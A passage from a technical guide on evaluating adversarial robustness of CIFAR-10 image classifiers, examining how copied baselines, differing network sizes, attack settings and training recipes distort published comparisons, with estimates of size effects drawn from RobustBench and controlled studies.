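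With the training limit doubled to 16/255, FAT is 4.06 points above PGD-AT and 1.16 above DAT. But the PGD-AT baseline was trained at 8/255, DAT probably was too, and the table has no baseline at the larger limit. In the paper's test of PGD-AT on ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose slightly as the limit increased, then dropped sharply above about 0.06, roughly the 16/255 that FAT could still use. So FAT's tolerance of a large limit is a real advantage, though a PGD-AT baseline trained at its own best limit might narrow the gap a little.

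### Why the two FAT tables don't give a size effect

The second FAT table uses WRN-34-10 and combines FAT with TRADES. Its TRADES baseline, 56.61% under PGD-20, was copied from the TRADES paper. FAT with TRADES reaches 55.98% at the usual training limit and 57.12% at 16/255.

Someone comparing the tables could notice that FAT scores 49.86% on WRN-32-10 and 57.12% on WRN-34-10, and conclude that two extra layers are worth 7.26 points. In the released code, though, the two labels build the same layers. Several other things changed between the tables:

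- The second table adds the TRADES loss, which is a change of method.
- Training lasts 85 epochs instead of 120, with a different learning-rate schedule.
- The test attack uses steps of 0.003 instead of 0.031/4, or about 0.00775.
- The test attack starts from the image itself instead of a random point.

Both columns are headed PGD-20, but the last two differences make even that label misleading. Twenty steps of 0.003 add up to 0.060, which is enough to reach the limit of 0.031 from the original image but not quite enough to cross the permitted range from one edge to the other, a distance of 0.062. Eight steps of 0.00775 are enough to cross it. A random start can therefore waste many of the steps in an attack that uses the smaller step size.

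The FAT authors had a reason to look into this. The TRADES paper describes an attack without a random start, but the TRADES code uses one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore tested the released TRADES network again with a random start and did the same with their own networks. These are the results in percent under PGD-20, with the step size fixed at 0.003:

| | No random start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
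| TRADES, released network | 56.61 | 57.18 |
| FAT with TRADES, training limit 16/255 | 57.12 | 57.67 |
| Difference | 0.51 | 0.49 |

FAT leads TRADES by about half a point when both networks face the same attack. Comparing FAT's 57.67 with the copied 56.61 for TRADES would roughly double the lead to 1.06 points, while comparing FAT's 57.12 with TRADES's 57.18 would turn it into a loss of 0.06. This mistake is easy to make because the script that trains FAT with TRADES prints accuracy measured with a random start, and comparing a number from its log with the published 56.61 mixes the two attacks. Even the half-point lead is weak evidence that the method made the difference, because the TRADES results come from a single trained network.

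Using a random start for both tables widens the gap between them to 7.81 points. The step sizes still differ, and the paper has no result that isolates the effect of that difference. The recipe and the TRADES loss also differ, so simply correcting for the attack would not isolate the effect of network size. The same paper's appendix includes a better comparison, in which WRN-58-10 is trained using FAT with TRADES and tested with the same attack as WRN-34-10.

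The second table's footnote credits the TRADES results to the TRADES paper, but the figures in two other columns, 54.47% under C&W and 55.47% under PGD-100, aren't in that paper's main table of attack results. For a network with the same clean accuracy and the same limit, TRADES reports 81.24% under an attack also called C&W, almost 27 points higher. The PGD-100 figure is also lower than the 56.43% that TRADES reports with 1,000 steps, so it can hardly come from the same attack settings. Most likely, FAT filled in the missing columns with its own attacks on the released network.

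### When copying is defensible

The main argument for copying a baseline's published figure is that researchers have little reason to tune somebody else's method, while those who introduced it wanted the figure to be as high as possible. Copying therefore protects the baseline from a careless rerun. TRADES reports 85.49% clean accuracy for a PGD-AT network trained on WRN-34-10 for a separate experiment, against the published 87.30%. The lower figure doesn't prove that the rerun was worse, because a network can give up clean accuracy for robustness, but it shows that a rerun can produce a different result.

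Reruns can also fail without warning. The FAT code includes PGD-AT as a special case, and the README by Zhang, Xu and colleagues has a command for it. The command sets `tau`, the number of extra attack steps after a misclassification, to 10 and `dynamictau` to `False`. But the script declares `dynamictau` with `type=bool`, and Python converts any non-empty text to true, including "False". The option stays on and replaces the 10 with 0, 1 and then 2 as training proceeds, so the script trains FAT instead of PGD-AT. Passing an empty string turns the option off. Someone who used the README's command for a baseline would be comparing FAT with itself, so copying the published PGD-AT figure would have been safer.

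The other argument against retraining every baseline is the computation it takes. With ten attack steps, 120 epochs of adversarial training take about 66 million forward and backward passes, counting each image separately. A paper with six baselines would need six times that, and more if it repeats each run. Requiring retraining would leave such comparisons to groups with large computing budgets.

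However, a copied figure also reflects the training recipe behind it, which may be impossible to reconstruct, as with the DAT row. The recipe can matter more than the method. Rice and colleagues concluded that stopping PGD-AT before it overfits could match the gains of nearly all the methods reported to improve on it. The 45.80 often repeated in tables was an accurate measurement of one network from 2017, but a poor guide to what PGD-AT could do by 2020. Copying a figure avoids the risk of tuning the baseline badly, but it also leaves out the general improvements in training that the new method uses.

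If the earlier authors released their network, attacking it again is usually the better compromise. Running PGD-20 on all 10,000 test images takes about 200,000 passes, or 1/330 of the training run above. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this for MART, measuring 58.24% for the released network and 59.13% for FAT with MART at the larger training limit. Because they used the same attack on both, the gap can't come from a difference in attacks, though the training recipes may still differ.

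Another good safeguard is a matched experiment on a smaller network. Wang and colleagues trained PGD-AT, CAT and DAT on an eight-layer network with the same recipe. Under PGD-20, DAT beat PGD-AT by 2.38 points on this network and by 2.90 points on the wide one, where the PGD-AT figure was copied from the 2017 paper. The similar leads make the copied comparison more believable, at least for robust accuracy. In clean accuracy, however, DAT was 5.9 points better than PGD-AT on the small network and 2.3 points worse on the wide one. This reversal could be due to the change of network or a difference in recipe, and we can't tell which from the copied row.

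Authors can reasonably copy a baseline number to show where their method stands among published results if the network, the data and the full attack settings match and they mark the row as copied. The gap should also be much larger than the half-point shifts that a random start can cause. FAT's 4.06-point lead over the published PGD-AT figure is large enough, so the claim that this FAT network is more robust to PGD-20 than the 2017 network is sound.

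The same row doesn't justify claiming that early stopping of the attack caused the 4.06-point difference, because the training limit changed and the recipe may have changed too. Copying a baseline figure is also indefensible if the attacks differ and a released network is available to test, or if the lead is as small as the one over TRADES. If the copied figure comes from a network of another size, then even perfect documentation can't show how accurate the baseline would be on the new method's network.

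## Estimate how much robust accuracy the size difference is worth

If nobody has retrained the baseline on the new method's network, the best estimate of the size effect comes from papers that trained another method on both networks. Published size effects on CIFAR-10 range from about zero to seven percentage points of robust accuracy, mostly because the papers compare different pairs of networks.

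### Pairs that one paper trained

Many papers have several entries on RobustBench, one for each network. The figures below are the lowest robust accuracy listed for each network in RobustBench's April 2026 copy, usually the AutoAttack result. The longest series is from Rebuffi and colleagues, who trained four networks with a million synthetic images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Robust | Gain over the row above |
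|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 83.53% | 56.66% | |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 87.33% | 60.73% | 4.07 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 88.54% | 64.20% | 3.47 |
| WRN-106-16 | 415 million | 88.50% | 64.58% | 0.38 |

The gain in robust accuracy per doubling of parameters falls from about 2.4 points in the first step to 1.2 in the second and 0.6 in the third. The first figure is rough because PreActResNet-18 belongs to a different family and does less computation per parameter. Even so, no single gain per doubling would fit all three steps.

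Rebuffi and colleagues used extra data, so their gains may not apply to methods trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Three papers without extra data trained both WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20, which has twice the width and four times the parameters. The wider network's robust accuracy was higher by 0.77 points in *LTD: Low Temperature Distillation for Robust Adversarial Training* (2021), 0.71 in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2021) and 0.79 in *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024). These gains are similar even though the second method's robust accuracy is about four points lower than that of the other two. In the data-filtering pair, clean accuracy was 0.44 points lower on the wider network, so part of that gain may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

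A larger increase in network size added only 1.35 points of robust accuracy in *LAS-AT: Adversarial Training with Learnable Attack Strategy* (2022), which went from WRN-34-10 to WRN-70-16, a network with nearly six times the parameters.

Replacing ResNet-18 with WRN-34-10 raised robust accuracy by 6.98 points in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), from 51.06% to 58.04%, and by 5.33 points in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022). Neither used extra data. If one side of a comparison used ResNet-18 and the other a wide network, size alone could account for five points or more, which is larger than most gains claimed for methods.

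These pairs probably show larger gains than is typical, because a group whose bigger network did no better than its smaller one has little reason to submit both. Each entry is also a single trained network, and the leaderboard doesn't list training recipes, so a group may have changed the recipe along with the size.

### A pair that mixes size with data

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) has two high entries on RobustBench, WRN-28-10 at 67.31% and WRN-70-16 at 70.69%. The 3.38-point difference can't be attributed to size alone because, according to the notes on RobustBench, the smaller network trained with 20 million synthetic images and the larger one with 50 million. The leaderboard has no entry from this paper for the larger network with 20 million images or the smaller one with 50 million, either of which would help separate the two effects.

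*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million synthetic images, a hundred times as many as Rebuffi and colleagues, and its results are 2.65 points higher on WRN-28-10 and 1.90 higher on WRN-70-16. If each doubling of the dataset adds the same number of points, going from 20 to 50 million images would add 0.4 or 0.5 points, leaving about 2.9 for the difference in size. This is only a guess, because the two papers may have used different recipes and image generators, and researchers often train for longer when they have more images.

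The same mistake can be much larger. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) reports robust accuracy of 67.73% for a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images and 57.09% for a WRN-34-10 trained with none. Treating the two networks as if they differed only in size would suggest that six more layers lower robust accuracy by more than ten points.

### A grid of depths and widths

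A controlled study avoids most of these problems. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues used PGD-AT to train twelve wide residual networks, combining four depths with three widths. They trained all twelve once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with the 500,000 extra images from Carmon and colleagues, using the same recipe for every network within each setting.

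They trained two networks for each combination, kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on separate validation images, and attacked it with two AutoAttack components and a PGD attack called MultiTargeted. On two older networks, this evaluation gave robust accuracy within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, first without and then with the extra images.

| Depth | Width factor 10 | Width factor 15 | Width factor 20 |
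|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 / 58.41 | 51.79 / 59.81 | 51.78 / 59.90 |
| 34 | 51.18 / 58.52 | 51.12 / 59.61 | 52.91 / 60.90 |
| 40 | 51.89 / 59.47 | 52.18 / 60.44 | 53.19 / 60.97 |
| 46 | 52.02 / 59.40 | 52.74 / 60.56 | 53.24 / 61.14 |

The WRN-28-10 figures are averages over ten runs, with a spread of ±0.23 points without extra data and ±0.25 with it. If these are standard deviations and the other networks vary as much, the difference between single runs of two networks has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points ($\sqrt{2} \times 0.23$) from chance alone. This variation would explain some odd results in the table, such as WRN-34-15 scoring 0.67 points below WRN-28-15 without extra data, despite having more layers and the same width.

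Averages over a whole row or column are safer. Increasing the width factor from 10 to 20 adds an average of 1.3 points without extra data and 1.8 with it. Increasing depth from 28 to 46 adds an average of 1.2 points without extra data and 1.0 with it. The largest network has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 2.44 points higher without extra data and 2.73 higher with it.

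Adding depth seems to gain those points with fewer extra parameters, because going from depth 28 to 46 less than doubles the parameter count, while doubling the width quadruples it. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 can be compared directly, because they have roughly 147 and 146 million parameters and each took about five hours to train. The deeper network was 0.96 points better without extra data and 0.66 better with it. In a less clear comparison, WRN-46-10, with about 66 million parameters, beat the 82-million-parameter WRN-28-15 by 0.23 points without extra data but lost by 0.41 with it. Gowal and colleagues concluded only that deeper networks *can* do better at the same parameter count, which is about all these results support.

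Perhaps the most common mismatch in published tables is WRN-28-10 against WRN-34-10. In the grid, the deeper network gains 0.38 points of robust accuracy without extra data and 0.11 with it, and neither gain is clearly different from zero. The same estimate applies when a coding mistake makes a depth setting of 32 build a 28-layer network. The mistake would probably lower robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point, which matters only when two methods are already close.

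### Does extra data enlarge the size effect?

In the grid, the average gain from doubling the width is half a point larger with extra data, but the average gain from depth is slightly smaller. The two settings also differ in batch size and training length, so the grid is only weak evidence that extra data makes width more valuable.

The leaderboard suggests a larger difference for very big networks. With extra data, four methods went from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16:

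- Rebuffi and colleagues gained 3.47 points with a million synthetic images.
- The final recipe in *Uncovering the Limits*, which adds TRADES and other improvements to PGD-AT, gained 3.11 with real extra images.
- *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* gained 2.72 with 100 million synthetic images.
- *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gained 2.31 with a million.

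The closest pair without extra data is LAS-AT's, which gained 1.35 points. It starts from WRN-34-10, but by the grid's estimate this accounts for only a few tenths of the difference. The final recipe of Gowal and colleagues provides similar evidence. Without extra data, its robust accuracy rose just 0.32 points, from 56.82% on WRN-34-20 to 57.14% on the much deeper WRN-70-16.

Extra data doesn't appear to increase the gain from size among smaller networks. Moving from a version of ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 raised robust accuracy by 5.16 points in *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2021), which used extra real images, and by 4.73 points in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2022), which used ten million synthetic ones. Both gains are below the 5.33 and 6.98 points of the two pairs trained without extra data.

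A plausible explanation is that ResNet-18 is too small even for the 50,000 original images, while a network the size of WRN-70-16 is large enough to overfit them. Extra data would then help mainly the largest networks. Past the first million images, though, the amount seems to matter less. WRN-70-16 outperformed PreActResNet-18 by 7.54 points with one million images in Rebuffi and colleagues' work, and by 7.60 points with 100 million in the 2021 paper.

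Except for the grid, all of this evidence compares different methods, and the explanation is untested here. Whether or not the explanation is right, an estimate for a method without extra data should come from pairs without extra data.

### More parameters in the wrong stage

All the estimates so far apply to networks of the usual shape, with the same number of blocks and the same width factor in all three stages. For other shapes, parameter count predicts robust accuracy poorly. Huang and colleagues (2021) used PGD-AT to train 125 variants of WRN-34-10, covering every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. Among networks of about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy under PGD-20 differed by about six points. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters did worse than some with 20 million, and the standard WRN-34-10 ranked 45th of the 125.

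The five best networks each had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Huang and colleagues then changed one stage at a time to find out which mattered. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. However, deleting the last stage entirely left robust accuracy two points below that of the standard network.

Narrowing the last stage also improved robust accuracy. With a width factor of 4 in that stage and 10 in the others, the network reached 54.99% under PGD-20, compared with about 52% for the standard WRN-34-10, which has 2.7 times as many parameters. This shape was then scaled up and down by multiplying all three widths by the same number.

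| Parameters | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

With the shape fixed, larger networks again do better, though the gains shrink as they do on the leaderboard. Successive quadruplings of the parameters added 3.17, 0.92 and 0.36 points. The finding that more parameters don't always help is therefore consistent with the results from the grid of depths and widths. Adding blocks or channels to every stage usually helps a little, but adding them only to the last stage can hurt.

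Most of these results were measured with PGD-20, and the main gain is smaller under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues compared the largest network in the table, which they call WRN-34-R, with a standard-shaped WRN-34-12 of 66.46 million parameters. With PGD-AT, WRN-34-R scored 2.26 points higher under PGD-20 but 0.85 higher under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gain was 1.63 points with TRADES, 1.27 with MART and 0.60 with extra data. These gains came at nearly equal network size and are comparable to the gain from doubling the width of WRN-34-10.

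Their proposed explanation is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. They prove that an upper bound on it grows with width and depth in a network with random weights, and they measured lower values in trained networks after shrinking the last stage. The measurements fit the explanation, but the proof adds little, because a higher upper bound doesn't mean the constant itself is higher, and training changes the weights.

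### A wider network may need a different TRADES weight

The size effect, as defined here, keeps the recipe fixed. That can understate what a method could achieve on a larger network, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found for TRADES. They split robust accuracy into two conditions. An image counts as robust only if

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) = f(x) \ \text{ for every permitted } \delta,$$

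where $f(x)$ is the predicted class. The first condition is ordinary correctness. The second, which they call perturbation stability, asks only that the prediction stays the same, right or wrong. An untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable and almost useless.

They trained 34-layer wide networks with width factors 1, 5 and 10, three times each, and attacked them with PGD-20. At first they kept the TRADES penalty weight at 6, the value from the original paper. Then they tried weights up to 21 and noted the best one for each width.

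| | Width factor 1 | Width factor 5 | Width factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, weight 6 | 76.26% | 84.44% | 84.90% |
| Stable, weight 6 | 69.33% | 68.27% | 67.25% |
| Robust, weight 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| Best weight | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Robust, best weight | 48.01% | 55.61% | 56.43% |

At a fixed weight, wider networks were more often correct but less stable. Between width factors 5 and 10, these changes nearly cancelled, and robust accuracy fell by 0.27 points. When each network used its best weight, the wider one was 0.82 points ahead. Results were similar for a version of PGD-AT with an adjustable weight, where the wider network went from 0.75 points behind to 1.42 ahead. The best weight for the widest network was the largest tested in that experiment, so the true best weight may be higher.

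This matters for copied baselines because the TRADES paper studied the penalty's weight on ResNet-18 and then trained WRN-34-10 with a weight of 6. Wu and colleagues estimate that a better weight would have added 2.25 points under PGD-20 but lowered clean accuracy from 84.90% to 82.21%. A new method tuned on WRN-34-10 could therefore beat the usual TRADES figure by two points through tuning alone.

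Whether extra width hurts robust accuracy depends on the attack. At weight 6, the network with width factor 10 did worse than the one with width factor 5 only under PGD. Under the three other attacks Wu and colleagues tested, it did better, by 0.88 points under C&W, 0.55 under FAB and 0.85 under Square Attack. The evidence that extra width lowers robust accuracy at a fixed weight is therefore weak. Retuning is still justified, because the widest network did best at weight 18 under all four attacks.

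Testing six weights on a wide network is expensive, so they proposed a shortcut called Width Adjusted Regularization. It starts by tuning the weight on a very thin network and recording $\zeta$, the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty at the end of training. While a wider network trains, the method adjusts its weight $w$ to keep the same ratio:

$$w_t = \max\left(w_{t-1} + \alpha\left(\zeta - \frac{l_{\text{clean}}}{l_{\text{penalty}}}\right),\ 0\right).$$

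The weight rises if the penalty is too large relative to the clean loss. On WRN-34-10 it settled at 16.43, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.46%, which matches manual tuning within the margin of error. Tuning the weight automatically took 50 GPU hours in total, compared with 192 for trying six weights. With extra data, it gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 60.02% on WRN-28-10 and 61.84% on WRN-28-20. Doubling the width therefore added 1.82 points, compared with 1.49 in the grid.

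### How a weak attack can inflate the gain

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, report an extreme case of a size effect that mostly disappeared under a better attack. They trained a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers at several widths. Under PGD, the version sixteen times wider than the narrowest was 10.14 points more robust. The difference fell to 0.41 points after they corrected two faults in the attack.

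The more important fault was the vanishing gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which affected wide networks more because they tended to be more confident. Lee and Chandrakasan fixed this by targeting the second most likely class, which keeps the loss large. The other fault comes from ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. A perturbation can switch units on or off, so a gradient computed beforehand may point the wrong way. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced both with smooth approximations when computing gradients, but still tested the resulting perturbations on the original network.

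They found a similar illusion when they shrank a 28-layer wide network by removing weights. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), measured robustness dropped by more than 25 points as the network shrank, but under the corrected attack it dropped by less than one. With weight decay, the smaller network seemed to gain 3.5 points, but the corrected attack reduced this gain to less than 0.4. So the uncorrected attack could make either the larger or the smaller network look more robust, depending on whether training used weight decay.

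None of these networks was adversarially trained, and the 10.14-point case also used a different threat model, which limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the perturbation. The 10.14-point figure therefore doesn't estimate the error in an ordinary CIFAR-10 comparison. For an adversarially trained 28-layer wide network, the corrections lowered accuracy under PGD only from 65.58% to 64.82%. But that 0.76-point drop is as large as the gain from many individual size steps, and Lee and Chandrakasan didn't test whether the error grows with width in adversarially trained networks.

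For some defences, robust accuracy can be much higher under PGD-20 than under stronger attacks. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART and extra data, and its robust accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Their MART result for WRN-28-10 was 58.25% under the stronger attacks, so the larger network is 2.38 points ahead if the training recipes match. Using the larger network's PGD-20 figure in that comparison would inflate the difference to 12.83 points.

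With their final TRADES-based recipe, by contrast, the choice of attack barely changed the size effect. The gain from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 was 3.08 points under PGD-40 and 3.11 under the stronger attacks. Since a reader can't know in advance whether the choice of attack will matter, it is safer to use a size effect measured with AutoAttack.

### Where the leading scores now stand

The controlled studies date from 2020 and 2021, when robust accuracy above 60% was new. In October 2020, *Uncovering the Limits* reported best results of 57.20% without extra data and 65.88% with it, both on WRN-70-16. The top entry in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is a WRN-94-16 that reached 73.71% using 300 million synthetic images.

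The same paper reports 71.59% for a WRN-82-8 trained with the same number of images. By the usual count, the two networks have about 79 and 366 million parameters, so 4.6 times as many parameters added 2.12 points. Greater size still improved robust accuracy at the top of the table in 2024, by about as much as in the older pairs with extra data.

Without extra data, the scores have hardly changed and size no longer determines the ranking. The WRN-34-20 from the data-filtering paper leads with 58.09%, followed by a WRN-34-10 with 58.04%. The two WRN-70-16 entries score lower, at 57.61% and 57.14%. The differences between these methods and recipes are as large as the effect of size.

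### Typical gains by size step

The table below lists the estimates. "Pairs" are leaderboard entries from the same paper, and "grid" is the study by Gowal and colleagues. "ResNet-18" includes PreActResNet-18.

| Size step | Extra images | Gain in points | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 | synthetic | 3.9 to 4.9 | three pairs |
| ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 | none | 5.3 to 7.0 | two pairs |
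| ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 | real or synthetic | 4.7 to 5.2 | two pairs |
| WRN-32-10 to WRN-34-10, both with five blocks per stage | any | about 0 | parameter count only |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-34-10 | none or real | 0.1 to 0.4 | grid |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-28-20 | none | 1.0 | grid |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-28-20 | real | 1.5 to 1.8 | grid, Wu and colleagues |
| WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 | none | 0.7 to 1.7 | three pairs, grid |
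| WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 | real | 2.4 | grid |
| WRN-34-10 to WRN-70-16 | none | 1.4 | one pair |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | real or synthetic | 2.3 to 3.5 | four pairs |
| WRN-70-16 to WRN-106-16 | synthetic | 0.4 | one pair |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest published gain. It is not a confidence interval, and a new method's gain could easily fall outside it, particularly where the table has only one or two results. Most gains come from one network at each size, so chance could move them by several tenths of a point. Where the grid and the pairs disagree, as they do by one point for WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 without extra data, the whole range is a better guide than its midpoint.

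The table also assumes a competent training recipe at both sizes, evaluation with AutoAttack or an equally strong attack, and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. It doesn't cover clean accuracy, which rose with size in most but not all of the pairs.

Other datasets need their own estimates. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Gowal and colleagues gained 1.19 points from WRN-28-10 to WRN-34-20, within the range expected from CIFAR-10. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that attack success falls by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size, but this trend comes from very different attacks and can't replace those estimates. Applied to the sevenfold step from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, it would predict a gain of about 11 points, roughly three to five times what the CIFAR-10 pairs show.

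## Work out what an unequal comparison can show

When a paper tests its new method on one network and copies the baseline result from a different network, readers can still learn something about the method's effect, sometimes just by knowing which network is larger.

Let $R(M,a)$ be the robust accuracy of method $M$ on network $a$. The paper reports $R(M,a)$ for the new method and $R(B,b)$ for a baseline $B$ on another network $b$. The missing result is $R(B,a)$, the baseline on the new method's network. Subtracting it and adding it back gives

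$$R(M,a) - R(B,b) = \underbrace{\left[R(M,a) - R(B,a)\right]}_{\text{method effect}} - \underbrace{\left[R(B,b) - R(B,a)\right]}_{\text{size effect}}.$$

The method effect is therefore the published gap plus the size effect. This holds whatever the missing number is, as long as both papers used the same training recipe.

### Four cases

Assume the baseline does at least as well on the larger network as on the smaller one, which is usual but not guaranteed. Then the size effect is zero or positive if the baseline has the larger network, and zero or negative if it has the smaller one. The table shows what can be concluded when the new method wins or loses by $g$ points.

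| Baseline's network | New method | Method effect | Is the new method better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | wins by $g$ | at least $g$ | yes |
| Larger | loses by $g$ | at least $-g$ | unknown |
| Smaller | wins by $g$ | at most $g$ | unknown |
| Smaller | loses by $g$ | at most $-g$ | no |

In the two unknown cases, whether the new method is better depends on how $g$ compares with the size effect, which readers can estimate from published gains for the same size step. For example, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-34-10 typically adds 0.1 to 0.4 points. If a new method on WRN-28-10 loses by 2 points to one on WRN-34-10, size is unlikely to be the reason, but if it loses by 0.3, readers can't tell whether size is the reason.

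*LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) provides a real example of a win over a smaller baseline. Its method trains on soft labels, which give some probability to classes other than the true one. One table ranks it with methods on networks of several sizes. LTD comes first with 58.19% on WRN-34-20, just above *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, which has 58.04% on WRN-34-10. The 0.15-point lead is only an upper bound on the method effect. On WRN-34-10, LTD reaches 56.90%, which is 1.14 points behind. Chen and Lee describe their method as more robust "with the same or smaller model size", which is true of every row in the table except this one. RobustBench lists their WRN-34-20 at 57.71%, which eliminates the lead.

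LAS-AT scores 57.61% on WRN-70-16, 0.43 points below the same WRN-34-10 baseline, despite using a much larger network. This alone is enough to conclude that LAS-AT is the less robust of the two setups. The comparison at equal size confirms it, since LAS-AT scores 56.26% on WRN-34-10, 1.78 points below the baseline.

### A loss that hides a gain

Losing to a larger baseline is the hardest result to interpret. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* modifies the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which TRADES uses to measure how far apart two predictions are. On RobustBench, it has 57.09% robust accuracy on WRN-34-10 without extra data, so it appears to lose by 0.52 points to LAS-AT, which has 57.61% on the larger WRN-70-16.

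Here the missing number exists, because LAS-AT also has the WRN-34-10 entry at 56.26%. The method effect is $57.09 - 56.26 = 0.83$ and the size effect is $57.61 - 56.26 = 1.35$, so

$$0.83 - 1.35 = -0.52.$$

On equal networks, the apparent loser is ahead by 0.83 points.

The split between method and size depends on which LAS-AT figure one uses, but the method effect is positive with either. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 55.52% for WRN-34-10, which would make the method effect 1.57 points and the size effect 2.09. This figure and the leaderboard's almost certainly come from different trained networks, because clean accuracy is 87.74% in the paper and 84.98% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's network is better for estimating the size effect, because clean and robust accuracy both rise from it to WRN-70-16. From the paper's network to WRN-70-16, clean accuracy falls by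 about two points, so some of the gain in robust accuracy probably comes from a trade-off with clean accuracy and not from size.

The training recipes may still differ. LAS-AT uses a second network to choose the strength, step size and number of steps of the training attack for each image. Jia and colleagues' WRN-70-16 version also includes adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its training images. The 0.83 points therefore measure the difference between two complete training setups on the same network, and the modified divergence may account for only part of it.

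### A narrow win over a larger network

LTD also has a WRN-34-10 entry on RobustBench, at 56.94%. The final recipe in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reaches 56.82% with the larger WRN-34-20. By the rule above, LTD's 0.12-point lead is a lower bound on its method effect.

The bound is small, and 0.12 points is slightly too high because the larger network's figure includes an extra attack, MultiTargeted, that LTD's doesn't. Under AutoAttack alone, the larger network scores 56.86%, which reduces the lead to 0.08 points, or eight test images. With the 56.90% that Chen and Lee report for their LTD network, the lead is four images. Chance could easily produce differences this small.

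A better estimate comes from filling in the other missing result, the new method on the baseline's network:

$$R(M,a) - R(B,b) = \left[R(M,b) - R(B,b)\right] - \left[R(M,b) - R(M,a)\right].$$

This version gives the method effect on the larger network and uses the new method's own size effect. LTD's leaderboard entry for WRN-34-20 is 57.71%, so the method effect on that network is 0.89 points, the size effect is 0.77, and the difference is again 0.12. The method effect on WRN-34-10 remains unknown because Gowal and colleagues don't report that network with their final recipe. The estimates so far of the gain from this size step range from 0.7 to 1.7 points, and Chen and Lee list a smaller gain of 0.45 points for *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Adding these gains to LTD's 0.08-point lead would put the method effect on WRN-34-10 at roughly 0.5 to 1.8 points.

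However, the recipes differ in almost every part. Chen and Lee followed the training procedures of TRADES and AWP and took their soft labels from a second network, which they had trained on clean images. Gowal and colleagues combined the following:

- the TRADES loss;
- weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones;
- a smooth activation function, SiLU, in place of ReLU;
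- batches of 512 images;
- early stopping.

The estimate of 0.5 to 1.8 points covers all these differences together. The best evidence for the effect of soft labels is elsewhere in Chen and Lee's table, where adding them to AWP on WRN-34-10 raises robust accuracy from 56.17% to 56.90%. The AWP figure comes from RobustBench, so the recipes may also differ slightly here, but the network and the main method are the same. Adding soft labels to TRADES on the same network gives a larger gain, from 53.08% to 55.09%.

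The choice of baseline can also change which case a method falls into. *MixACM* (2021), which transfers robustness from an already trained network, reports 53.93% on WRN-34-10 with a spread of ±0.77. Its table includes two WRN-34-20 baselines, and the new method beats the one at 53.42% by 0.51 points and loses to the one at 54.39% by 0.46. The second baseline is *Bag of Tricks*, which Chen and Lee list at 53.94% on WRN-34-10, so the apparent loss becomes a tie when the networks match.

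### When the lower bound fails

A win over a larger network is convincing only if the baseline was a good one. To see how the recipe enters, let $R_r$ be robust accuracy with the new paper's recipe and $R_s$ with the baseline's. The gap then has a third part:

$$\text{gap} = \text{method effect} + \underbrace{\left[R_r(B,a) - R_s(B,a)\right]}_{\text{recipe effect}} - \text{size effect}.$$

The method effect is now measured with both methods using the new recipe, and the size effect is measured with the baseline's recipe. The gap is a lower bound only if the size effect is at least as large as the recipe effect. A better recipe can easily improve robustness more than a larger network does. Gowal and colleagues changed one setting at a time for PGD-AT on WRN-28-10 without extra data. Their standard recipe, with 200 epochs, reached 50.80%.

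| Change to the recipe | Robust accuracy, change in points |
|---|---|
| 50 epochs instead of 200 | −3.55 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule instead of two sudden drops | −3.31 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +0.80 |
| Training limit of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | +1.01 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 |

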